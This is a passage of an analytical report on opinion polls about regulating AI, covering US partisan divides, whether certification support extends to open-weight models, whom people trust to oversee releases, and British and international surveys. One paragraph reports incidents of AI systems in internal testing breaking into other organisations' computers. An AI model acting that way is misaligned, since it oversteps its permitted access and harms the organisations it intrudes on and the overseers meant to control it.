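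| Put the public ahead of innovation (Balara, 2026) | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| Want more regulation (Navigator Research, 2026) | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) | 80% | – | 58% |

Sampling may explain part of this, since the AI Policy Institute and the Maryland program used opt-in panels and Annenberg didn't. But Fox News drew its sample at random from a national voter file and found a gap of only 6 points, so the questions probably matter more. Many Republicans dislike the word "regulation", and saying in 2026 that the government had done too little meant criticising a Republican administration.

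Party loyalty can also work in the other direction. On May 7, 2026, while Trump was considering an order on vetting, the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov asked 1,000 people whether the White House should vet AI systems for safety. In *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order to Protect Americans*, Mitchell (2026) reports that 82% said yes and 4% said no. Support was 90% among Trump voters and 79% among Harris voters. The mention of the White House probably helps explain why support was higher among Trump voters, though most Harris voters also supported vetting by an administration they had voted against.

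Independents were the least supportive group in the Maryland survey by a wide margin. They were also the most likely to have read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI (46%, compared with 27% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats).

### Would people apply the same rule to open weights?

Someone who wants the government to control the release of open weights might argue from these polls as follows:

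1. Most Americans want powerful AI models to have government approval before release.
2. When they said so, they had downloadable models in mind, or they would treat such models in the same way.
3. So most Americans want developers to need government approval before they publish a model's weights.

The January 2025 survey is reasonable evidence for the first step. The conclusion also depends on the second step, an assumption that no pollster seems to have tested. People who say yes to inspecting "places that sell food" may want health inspectors to visit restaurants but not a school bake sale.

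There is good reason to doubt that respondents had downloadable models in mind. The Maryland briefing's examples were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude, which most people use through a company's website or app. The certification question was about "companies developing advanced AI systems", which leaves out a student who retrains a downloaded model and posts the result. Whether that student would need a new certificate is an important question for open models but hardly arises for closed ones.

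It is more plausible that people would treat open and closed models alike if somebody explained the difference. The certification option was meant to prevent biological weapons and cyberattacks, and those dangers are at least as serious when anyone can alter a model and nobody can withdraw it. Few people seem to like open release enough to exempt it from certification. In polls from 2023 and 2024, only 15% to 23% favoured it. If the share was similar among the January 2025 respondents, then between 50% and 58% of them preferred certification to no regulation without favouring open release, even if everyone who favoured open release also preferred certification. But many of them may have been undecided about openness, and arguments about privacy or cost could have persuaded some of them to support it.

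Respondents to the January 2025 survey read the warning that an export ban could threaten open-source models before they reached the certification question. The ban still had 63% support, and 73% preferred certification to no regulation, so at least 36% of the sample (63 + 73 − 100) backed both. But the warning took up half a sentence, and many respondents may have missed it.

All this evidence is indirect. For a majority of the whole sample to want open weights certified, about two-thirds of the people who chose certification over no regulation would have to want this (50/73 ≈ 0.68), assuming that nobody else does. That seems quite possible, but the polls can't confirm it.

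Even if Americans did want government approval before release, "control" would be too strong a word for it, because a certifying board can refuse permission but can't force a company to publish a model. People who support checks also don't always want the government to do them. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, and 48% wanted the government to.

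A pollster could test the second step with a split-ballot experiment, which gives random halves of a sample different wordings. One half would answer the certification question about a model that people use through a company's website, and the other half about a model that anyone can download and change, and nobody can take back. Support might be higher in the second half because the release is permanent, or lower because the rule would also bind universities and hobbyists.

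## Whom do Americans trust to decide?

When pollsters offer Americans a broad list of possible overseers for AI, none wins a majority. Independent experts tend to come first when they are listed, and many people pick nobody or aren't sure. No American poll appears to have asked who should decide whether a developer may publish a model's weights, so the evidence comes from questions about regulating, handling or managing AI in general.

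### Competence, motives and independence

Pollsters usually ask whom people "trust", but people can trust a body in one respect and distrust it in another. Three matter for release authority:

- Competence: the body can tell whether a model is dangerous.
- Motives: it wants what is good for the public.
- Independence: nobody with a stake in the answer can overrule it, sack its members or cut off its money.

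A safety researcher at an AI company may understand its new model better than anyone else, and may want to keep it private if it is dangerous, but a chief executive who needs the revenue can overrule her. A retired judge has no such boss and may have equally good motives, but couldn't evaluate the model without help. So when a poll finds that people distrust an institution, the remedy depends on why they distrust it. Hiring experts would make the institution more competent, but making it independent would require changing who appoints and pays its members.

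### The RAND survey

The closest look at this subject comes from RAND, an American policy research institute. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 adults through RAND's standing panel in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match census figures for age, sex, race, education and income. RAND initiated the survey itself and funded it from its own income and philanthropic gifts, according to its *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which covers other questions from the same survey.

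In one question, respondents rated how important it was that the most capable AI systems, defined as those that match or exceed human abilities, be "monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". The question's examples of such an entity were the US government and a non-profit organisation. On a ten-point scale, 78% chose 6 or higher and 48% chose 10. Few people would object to oversight by somebody "responsible", and respondents could choose 10 with either a federal agency or a charity in mind. The answers therefore show support for oversight but not who people want to provide it.

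The survey then asked about increasingly capable AI systems: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents picked one answer from a list in random order:

- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

"None of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of the people who chose something else picked one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

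That ranking implies that more than a fifth of the sample chose "none of the above". If N is the share who chose it, the partnerships together had more than half of the remaining 1 − N, so the more popular of the two had more than (1 − N)/4. "None of the above" ranked higher still, so N > (1 − N)/4, and therefore N > 1/5. The partnerships may not have had a majority of the whole sample. If 30% chose "none of the above", for example, the partnerships could have had more than half of the rest with as little as 36% of the whole sample.

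### What does "none of the above" mean?

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion. The list had no "not sure" option, so undecided people had few other choices. Many people choose "not sure" when a poll offers it. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in early 2026 whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, 33% weren't sure. The share was 42% among people who hadn't used AI in the past month.

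But the answer could also mean that a respondent distrusted every candidate. In October 2026, Navigator Research gave people the option of saying they trusted none of the listed bodies to regulate AI, and 17% chose it, even though the list included independent experts. In the Little Tech Association's poll, the share was nearly half.

Some respondents may have chosen "none of the above" carelessly. In an earlier survey, GovAI, an AI policy research centre, found that a similar non-answer was more common among inattentive respondents, judged by how long they took to finish. RAND's random ordering of the options may have made this worse. If "none of the above" was also shuffled, some respondents saw it above the options it was meant to refer to.

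All three explanations probably account for some of the answers. It would be useful to know the proportions, because people with no opinion might come to accept an authority that does its job well, while people who distrust every candidate would start out opposed to whichever one got the power.

### Who chose what

Sargent and colleagues also used a regression to examine which respondents favoured which option. The model compares each option with "none of the above" and estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. The table converts their coefficients into odds ratios. A ratio of 1.14 means the odds of choosing that option over "none of the above" are 14% higher. Ratios in brackets are not statistically distinguishable from 1, the value for no effect.

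| Characteristic | Multinational partnership | Public-private partnership | Private firms | US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI | (0.96) | (1.04) | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Each extra point of importance given to oversight | 1.23 | (1.02) | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Each extra point of importance given to US leadership in AI | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.26 |
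| Household income of $100,000 or more, compared with under $25,000 | 2.25 | 2.93 | (1.17) | (0.60) |
| Men, compared with women | 1.38 | 2.57 | 2.58 | (1.35) |

People who worried more about China were more likely to choose American institutions. A five-point increase in concern was associated with roughly double the odds of choosing the US government (1.14⁵ ≈ 1.9). But concern about China had no detectable link with choosing either partnership. Sargent and colleagues suggest that tensions with China may have to ease before Americans accept governance by institutions outside the United States. That goes beyond this result, since more worried respondents were not measurably less likely to choose a multinational partnership.

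The paper also says that even people who see AI as a national competition were more likely to favour multinational governance if they cared more about oversight. The regression doesn't test this, because it estimates a single effect of caring about oversight for the whole sample. The effect could be weaker or absent among the people most worried about China.

Richer respondents, including those earning $50,000 to $100,000, were more likely than the poorest to choose a partnership. Men were more likely than women to choose private firms or either partnership. The model compares each choice with "none of the above", so these results may partly reflect who was willing to name anyone. Poorer people and women may have had less confidence in the options, or less of an opinion about them.

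### Running a model is different from releasing it

Choosing who should "manage and operate" a system is different from choosing who should decide on its release. People trust airlines to fly planes but want an aviation regulator to decide which planes are safe to fly. A respondent who chose private firms may have thought that only they could run such a complicated system, and still have wanted a government board to approve it. The question seems to be more about who is competent to run the system, though people may also have chosen partnerships because the partners can watch one another.

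Whom Americans trust seems to depend on whether they are asked about building AI or managing it. In a 2018 survey, GovAI (2019) found that they put the most trust in the US military and universities to build AI, but trusted technology companies and non-governmental organisations more than the government to manage it.

RAND's question bears indirectly on open weights, since anyone with suitable hardware can operate a model whose weights are public. If a respondent wanted a multinational partnership to be the only operator of the most capable systems, the weights of those systems couldn't be published. But the question didn't include the word "only", so a respondent may have wanted the partnership to run its own model alongside everyone else's.

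### The winner depends on the list

Other polls have given respondents different options. In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). In February 2026, a Morning Consult poll for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, asked 1,976 adults whom they trusted on AI decisions (ITIF, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026).

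| Poll | Main answers | What it seems to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Balara, December 2025 | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, president 11%, no regulation about 10% | Who should have the job, for any reason |
| ITIF, February 2026 | Independent scientific or ethics board 22%, military 14%, AI companies 14%, not sure 25% | Mostly independence and competence |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Federal government 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% | Which level of government should lead |
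| Navigator Research, October 2026 (three choices) | Independent experts 48%, new federal agency like the FDA 33%, AI companies 21%, international organisation 21%, none 17% | Mostly independence and competence |

The tech industry came first in the Fox poll only because the poll listed the states, Congress and the president separately. Together, these three parts of government had 61%, more than twice the industry's share. The industry's lead over Congress was also within the margin of error for a gap of this kind, about 4.5 points. The poll didn't offer experts or an independent agency as options, so people who wanted a regulator independent of politicians had to choose something else.

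How a question describes the federal government also seems to matter. In the Annenberg survey, 78% of those who chose a level of government chose the federal one (52/67). In the Fox poll, 57% did (35/61), counting Congress and the president together. The Fox poll sampled voters and the Annenberg survey sampled adults, but a plausible reason for the difference is that "the federal government" can make people think of expert civil servants, while "Congress" and "the president" make them think of particular politicians.

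Even the patterns by age and sex change between polls. In the Fox poll, women and younger voters leaned towards the tech industry, while men and voters over 65 leaned towards Congress. In RAND's survey, men were more likely than women to choose private firms, and the youngest generation was the least likely. The polls could differ because overseeing AI and operating it are different jobs, but the reversal is still a reason not to rely much on any one survey's demographic findings.

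Independent experts are relatively trusted in surveys that describe them in several different ways. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, respondents most trusted independent experts and nonprofits to ensure safeguards, ahead of tech companies, federal agencies and elected officials. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 people in January and February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026).

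The polls' descriptions of the experts probably raised support for them. Navigator's option described experts from outside government and the AI industry, two groups people often distrust. The ITIF option had "independent" and "scientific" in its name. Neither poll seems to have mentioned that voters can't remove such experts, or that the experts would need a company's cooperation to examine an unreleased model. Someone would also have to appoint and pay them. Under the White House accord, the companies hire their own outside auditors, who may be competent and well-meaning but depend on the companies for their fees.

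Support for international bodies depends even more on how they are described. RAND's "multinational partnership" was one of the two leading choices among people who named a candidate, but only 21% of Navigator's respondents put an international organisation "such as one run by the United Nations" among their three choices. In the May 2026 Fox News poll that Balara reported, voters split 51% to 49% over whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. Fathom found that support for international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) dropped sharply when the question made clear that the United States would give up some control.

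An international body with authority over releases would involve that loss of control, because it could forbid an American company to publish a model even if Congress and the president approved. RAND's respondents may have imagined allies working on a shared project, which would require the United States to give up much less. Their answers are weak evidence that Americans would accept giving other countries a vote on what American companies release.

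### Neither party, but perhaps both

Americans have little confidence in either party on AI. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in September 2026, 23% trusted the Democrats to do a better job of handling AI and 21% trusted the Republicans, while 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. The 2-point gap between the parties is well within sampling error. On President Trump's handling of AI, 31% approved and 67% disapproved, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Many people answer questions about the parties out of loyalty, so the party figures are weak evidence of which party understands AI.

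This may help explain why 74% of voters in the autumn Harvard and Harris survey, which MediaPost covered, wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. If the two polls' populations were alike, at least 13% of people (39 + 74 − 100) would distrust both parties on AI but still want an agency that involves both. A person can hold both views if they expect either party to abuse the power alone but hope that sharing it would prevent this.

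The word "bipartisan" therefore appeals mainly to a wish for independence from whichever party is in power, but it doesn't guarantee independence from politics. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign-finance law, has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. It needs four votes to act, so it has often deadlocked. A deadlock on a similar board for AI would keep a model's weights private if release required the board's approval. If developers could release a model unless the board objected, a deadlock would let them publish the weights, and nobody could reverse that later.

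### Distrust of companies

The clearest evidence on whether Americans trust the motives of tech companies and the government comes from a survey about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, report that 71% of 2,980 Americans surveyed in October didn't trust big tech companies at all to act in society's best interest when developing data centres, and 59% didn't trust the national government at all to do so. People who distrust a company's motives for building data centres may well distrust its motives for releasing models too, but the survey didn't cover model releases.

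Broader questions find a similar mood:

- In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. The question didn't say what they would be trusted to do.
- A Pew survey found that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. "Responsibly" covers both competence and motives, since a company can fail through carelessness or greed.
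- Only 15% trusted AI companies to make key decisions about AI in a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, reported in Futurum's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*. Anthropic ran that survey, so a sponsor hostile to AI companies can't explain the result.

Some pollsters include the distrust in the wording of their questions. In May 2023, the Tech Oversight Project's *Nationwide Survey* (2023) offered 1,208 registered voters the view that Congress should drive AI policy because it represents the public interest, whereas technology companies are motivated by profit. Of these voters, 41% chose this option, but some of them may have agreed with the remark about profit without having much faith in Congress.

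A poll of 1,502 registered voters in September 2026 has a similar problem. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. The poll was for Who Decides, a new nonprofit. Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, reports that its founder, Alex Bores, is a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. He then lost a race for Congress in which a group partly funded by OpenAI's president spent more than $7.6 million against him (Gioino, 2026).

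Bores's group has a stake in the answer, and the choice as Gold describes it is lopsided, because few people want billionaires to decide anything for them. "The public" also can't examine each model before release. It would have to act through Congress, a regulator, a referendum or some other institution, and people who disagree about which one could all have given the same answer. The result is good evidence that voters dislike leaving AI to rich executives, but it doesn't show which alternative they prefer. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about.

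### Should companies be able to refuse the government?

Despite this distrust, 67% of respondents in ITIF's February 2026 poll said private technology companies had a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government wanted to use them differently. At the time, the Department of War was threatening to penalise Anthropic over its limits on military use. When asked about the trade-off explicitly, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to impose such limits, including bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% said companies should have to give the military full access.

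In another poll, people preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. This is compatible with the ITIF result because the two polls concern different powers. Safety standards let the government stop a company from doing something dangerous, while ITIF asked whether a company could refuse to help the government do something. A person can support both powers, just as they can want doctors to be licensed but free to refuse to take part in an execution.

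The ITIF poll contains some evidence that people want companies to act as a check without trusting them much. 67% of the sample thought companies had a responsibility to set limits, but only 14% named AI companies as the body they trusted most on AI decisions, so at least 53% held the first view without naming companies as most trusted. The responsibility question is probably about duty rather than trust, since people often assign duties to those they distrust.

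Polls that let people assign responsibility to more than one body give similar results. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, Balara found that 54% of voters wanted the tech industry to have a great deal of responsibility for AI, 51% wanted the federal government to, and 39% wanted state governments to. At least 22% must have chosen two or more of these, because the shares add up to 144% and each voter could choose at most three. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 54% thought the government should write the rules for AI companies, and about as many thought the companies should work together on shared rules.

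None of these polls included a question about whether people wanted the bodies sharing responsibility to be able to stop each other. Two bodies can share a job by dividing the work, without either having that power.

Many of ITIF's respondents may also have simply agreed with the limits. Only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, and 54% thought AI-powered mass surveillance was too dangerous and violated civil liberties. To find out whether they supported the company's authority, a pollster would have to ask about a limit they disliked, such as one that stopped the government from using a company's model to defend hospitals from hackers. Support might then be much lower.

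Party loyalty probably played a part too. On the explicit trade-off, 58% of Democrats but only 43% of Republicans sided with the companies, under a Republican administration. Similarly, 57% of Democrats opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply, while 54% of Republicans supported it. These positions could well reverse under a Democratic president. Also, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute with Anthropic, so many were probably reacting to the survey's description of it.

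If the developer and the government could each check the other, a model's weights would be released only if both agreed. The government could forbid publication but couldn't require it. This would keep more models closed than letting either one decide alone.

But once a company has published a model's weights, it can do little to enforce limits on how others use them. Its licence can prohibit autonomous weapons, and the company may be able to sue a user who breaks the terms, but it can't cut off an army that runs the model on its own computers. People who want companies to be able to refuse the government therefore have a reason to be wary of open release, at least for models that a government could misuse. No pollster appears to have explained this to respondents before asking for their views.

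## What do people in Britain and other countries want?

British surveys cover the powers a regulator should have over AI in more detail than American ones. About nine in ten people want somebody outside the companies to be able to halt a harmful product, and about as many want proof of safety before a launch. But British pollsters do not appear to have asked whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models, and a power to halt a product is much less effective once its weights are public. International surveys have mostly covered whom people trust to regulate AI, and the answers vary widely between countries.

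### The power to stop a harmful product

The most careful British evidence is in *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research body, produced with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. It surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024.

The respondents came from a probability panel run by the research organisation NatCen, which invited 5,650 members. Of these, 62% took part. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, 222 respondents answered by telephone, so people could take part without going online. Panel members had already taken part in an earlier survey, such as British Social Attitudes, and then agreed to join the panel. The 62% overstates the response a little because it leaves out everyone who refused at those stages. The sample should still resemble the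 population better than a pool of volunteers would.

Respondents rated how important it was that the government or independent regulators, and not just private companies, should have four powers:

- to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm to the public
- to monitor the risks of AI systems
- to develop safety standards
- to get information about safety from developers.

The power to stop use was important to 88% of respondents, and more than 75% thought it "very important" for public bodies to have powers of this kind. The institute's press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), reported this as over 75% saying that the government or regulators, rather than private companies alone, should oversee AI safety. That wording is less precise than the finding, since a person can want officials to be able to stop use and still leave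 most everyday checking to companies.

The question also grouped the government with independent regulators, so we can't tell from the 88% which of the two people prefer. Another question, which separated them, asked who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely. 58% named an independent regulator and 58% named the companies that develop AI, so at least 16% named both. People aged 18 to 44 favoured companies, while those over 55 favoured regulators.

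Younger people may trust companies more, but they may also have understood "responsible" differently. A carmaker is responsible for fitting working brakes, but hardly anyone thinks it should decide for itself whether the car is roadworthy. So the 58% who named developers may include many who want a regulator to approve releases.

Half of the sample felt current decisions about AI didn't represent their views and values, while 27% felt they did. In Northern Ireland, 48% wanted an oversight committee that included citizens to be responsible for safety, a higher share than in the other UK nations, though the sample there was small.

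### Independent of whom?

The Ada Lovelace Institute returned to the subject in late 2025, polling 1,928 UK adults solely about regulation. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers and 84% feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest.

The institute's own account is more cautious. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% thought it important for AI to be regulated independently, and 84% were concerned about the government putting the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. These answers don't show that people want a new regulator or expect the government to favour the sector. But only 1% said independent regulation was "not at all" important, so few people seem to reject the idea.

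The two results together suggest that many Britons want a regulator to be independent of ministers as well as of companies. Most people were worried that the government would be too close to the companies, but fewer distrusted the companies themselves. In the same poll, 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), a repost of the press release, gives the share who did trust them.

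In the same poll, 89% of respondents wanted AI products and services to be proven safe before launch, even if that caused delays, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules.

Parker argues from these results that AI should be "safe before sale". But developers usually give open weights away, and respondents asked about "products and services" may not have thought of a free download. The poll shows support for approval before launch of things people buy or log in to. Applying it to open weights requires the same extra assumption as applying the American polls on certification.

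### ControlAI's polls

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns for laws against developing superintelligence (AI far smarter than people). It commissioned YouGov to survey 2,344 British adults on January 16 and 17, 2025. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that 87% of respondents would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and that 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

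ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) adds that 71% supported a licensing regime and 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute. It describes the 87% result, presumably from the same question, as support for "a safety regime for AI development", which could mean something other than proof before release. It also reports that 74% wanted to make the institute a regulator. At the time, the institute tested companies' models before release but could not order changes or rule that a model was too dangerous.

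ControlAI openly advocates licensing and the safety regime. It released the poll alongside a statement by 16 lawmakers calling for new laws on superintelligent AI, and its director, Andrea Miotti, told Perrigo that the rules should be narrow and apply only to the most powerful models. These aims give ControlAI a reason to ask about dangers and not about what a licence would cost a small company. But its choice of topics can't explain all of the support, because the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has a broader agenda, got similar results. *UK AI Compass*, a separate British survey, also found that 78% wanted the AI Security Institute or a similar body to have real powers to make AI systems safe.

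Licensing got 16 points less support than proof of safety. That may be because "licence" sounds like paperwork, or because some people want developers to meet a standard without asking permission. Licensing comes closer than proof of safety to giving someone authority over releases, but that depends on which activity requires the licence. A company might need a licence to train a large model but not to publish its weights.

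British pollsters seem to have come closest to asking who should decide on releases in a YouGov survey from October 2023. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 70% of respondents thought the government should have the power to prohibit AI models from being released. The question is three years old and covered both open and closed models. It also gave the power to the government, which 84% later suspected of having the wrong priorities. Someone who holds both views might support a government veto only because the question didn't mention an independent regulator.

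### Blame and control

In 2026, after reports that AI systems under internal testing had got into other organisations' computers, YouGov asked Britons who was most responsible for such incidents. Most (56%) chose the company that "built and deployed" the system, while 14% chose individual researchers or engineers and 8% chose government or regulators.

YouGov also asked which rules should be in place to prevent this. It found that 64% supported making companies legally liable for the damage, 61% supported stricter government regulation of testing, 42% supported independent audits before deployment, and 24% supported industry self-regulation. People can evidently blame a company for an accident and still want the government to set rules to prevent others.

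Support for audits (42%) may be lower than support for mandatory testing in the other two polls (82%) partly because of how the question was asked. The shares add up to 191%, so respondents could choose more than one measure, and people choosing from a list often leave out things they would accept if asked about them separately. Respondents may also know less about third-party audits than about government regulation.

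Open weights complicate both questions, because one company may build a model and another may deploy it. A Chinese laboratory could publish a model, a start-up in Leeds could retrain it, and one of the start-up's customers could lose its data when the model goes wrong. The people who blamed the company that "built and deployed" the system might blame the laboratory for publishing the weights or the start-up for changing them. If they would blame only the start-up, they have less reason to want anyone to control publication.

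### Left and right

Support for rules on AI varies little with political outlook in Britain. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, compared the third of respondents furthest to the left with the third furthest to the right, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian third. They used data from the two institutes' survey, so their results give more detail about the same people but don't independently confirm the survey's findings.

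| What would make people more comfortable with AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws that prohibit some uses and guide all others | 76% | 70% | 77% | 67% |
| Assurance that a government regulator found the AI acceptable | 58% | 55% | 58% | 54% |

People on the right were warier of regulation, as Sippy and colleagues had expected, but only slightly. Three of the four differences remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, ethnicity and digital skills. Income and digital skills seemed to matter more than politics.

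Supporters of open release often defend it as a matter of freedom, so the libertarian result is relevant here. Libertarians were the group most in favour of laws. They were also more worried than authoritarians about police use of facial recognition. Many of them may therefore want laws that restrain the state's use of AI, and those who do could well oppose letting the state decide which models are published.

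The table also shows that people of every outlook found laws more reassuring than a regulator's approval. In the whole sample, 72% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable, up from 62% two years earlier. But comfort is an indirect measure of who people want to decide. Someone who distrusts AI might not be reassured by a regulator's approval and still want the regulator to have a veto.

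### Stopping use and preventing release

Once a model's weights are public, a regulator's power to stop its use works best on the people least likely to do deliberate harm. If a regulator discovers that a chatbot gives good instructions for making a nerve agent, and the developer hosts the model, the regulator can order the developer to stop serving British users, and the model is gone from Britain within hours. If the weights are public, a hospital or bank that runs the model will still comply with the order, because it has lawyers and wants to stay within the law, but the order won't stop a man who wants the nerve agent and has already downloaded the weights.

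In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll of late 2025, 89% of respondents wanted public bodies to be able to halt the use and distribution of AI tools "found to cause harm". That power would apply only after someone had found the harm. If the tool were an openly released model, platforms that obeyed would remove the file, which would slow new downloads, but existing copies would remain.

| Power | Support | What it could do about open weights |
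|---|---|---|
| Stop the use of a harmful product (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) | 88% | Bind law-abiding users |
| Halt use and distribution after harm (Parker, 2025) | 89% | Also slow new downloads |
| Hold products back until proved safe (Parker, 2025) | 89% | Prevent publication, if a free download counts as a product |
| Require a licence (ControlAI, January 2025) | 71% | Depends on what needs the licence |
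| Prohibit a model's release (ControlAI, October 2023) | 70% | Prevent publication |

The 88% and the 70% don't show that Britons prefer to act late, because the questions came from different sponsors in different years, and one asked whether a power was important while the other asked whether the government should have it. As many people wanted products held back until proved safe as wanted the power to halt them afterwards. The more likely problem is that most respondents were thinking of services like ChatGPT, for which holding a product back and halting it later achieve nearly the same thing.

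The same assumption affects support for building in safety from the start. In a poll for a group that fights child sexual abuse material, four in five UK adults wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe by design", according to MLex's *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*. If regulators checked only the design, they would approve an open-weight model even if other people could later remove its safeguards through further training.

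Even a British veto on release would cover few of the models that worry people, since Parliament can't stop a company in California or Hangzhou from posting a model online. In ControlAI's 2023 poll, 78% supported a global AI watchdog and 8% opposed it. Support was nearly as high among people who had voted to leave the European Union (81%) as among those who had voted to remain (85%). Leave voters might feel differently about a watchdog that could overrule the British government, a power that doesn't seem to have been mentioned in the poll.

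### Whom other countries trust

In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The table shows the share of people in selected countries who had at least some trust in each of the four (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*).

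| | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| Canada | 64% | 57% | 33% | 17% |
| Australia | 65% | 59% | 30% | 15% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
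| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |

The American and Chinese governments have the most direct power over the release of leading models, because most of the developers are in those two countries. People also trusted these two governments least. Canada and Australia are allies of the United States, but about a third or fewer of their people trusted it to regulate AI. Trust in the EU was 24 points higher in Canada and 29 points higher in Australia.

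Kenya and Nigeria are the exceptions. Kenyans trusted all three foreign powers somewhat more than their own country, and Nigerians trusted them far more. So people don't always want their own government to be in charge.

The EU is the nearest thing in the survey to an international AI regulator. It has a broad AI law, and its member states have agreed to be bound by such laws. In the nine members that Pew surveyed, the median share who trusted the EU on AI was 54%, and the median for people's own country works out at 55%. This suggests that countries can share authority over AI without losing public trust. But trust differed widely between groups. In Germany, 43% of people with a favourable view of the Alternative for Germany, a right-wing populist party, trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of everyone else.

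Some of this trust has little to do with AI. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who disliked it. Few respondents are likely to have known much about any foreign country's AI rules, and many presumably answered based on their general opinion of the country.

People can also trust their own country while being suspicious of its government. In one survey, 57% of British adults trusted Britain to regulate AI effectively, and in another later that year, 84% were concerned that the government would favour the technology sector. If the two samples were alike, at least 41% (57 + 84 − 100) held both views. Perhaps they believed that Britain has capable regulators but worried that ministers would pressure them.

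### International law, and companies

Pew's question left out companies and international agreements, but a study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG included both. The study covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, beginning in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that clear majorities in every country surveyed supported international law and regulation on AI. People also wanted regulation by their national government, and by government and industry together. They typically preferred these to self-regulation or an independent AI regulator.

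The last of these seems to contradict the British polls, where independence was popular. The results may differ because the polls compared the independent body with different alternatives. The Ada Lovelace Institute's polls contrasted public oversight with leaving matters to companies, or raised the fear that ministers would favour companies. Someone in another country who hears "independent AI regulator" next to "government" may think of a body that answers to nobody.

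In almost all of the 47 countries, at least half of respondents endorsed every form of regulation offered, including self-regulation. These answers don't show who respondents think should decide when a company wants to publish a model and the government objects. The study is better evidence that people want AI regulated, since 70% thought regulation was necessary and 43% thought their country's existing laws were sufficient.

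Confidence in industry was higher in emerging economies than in rich ones, even after the researchers allowed for age and education. China, India and Nigeria were among the six countries with the most positive attitudes to AI overall. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier research, also found more optimism about AI in China and India than in Britain or the United States. It found that the public generally had only low to moderate trust in technology companies to govern themselves.

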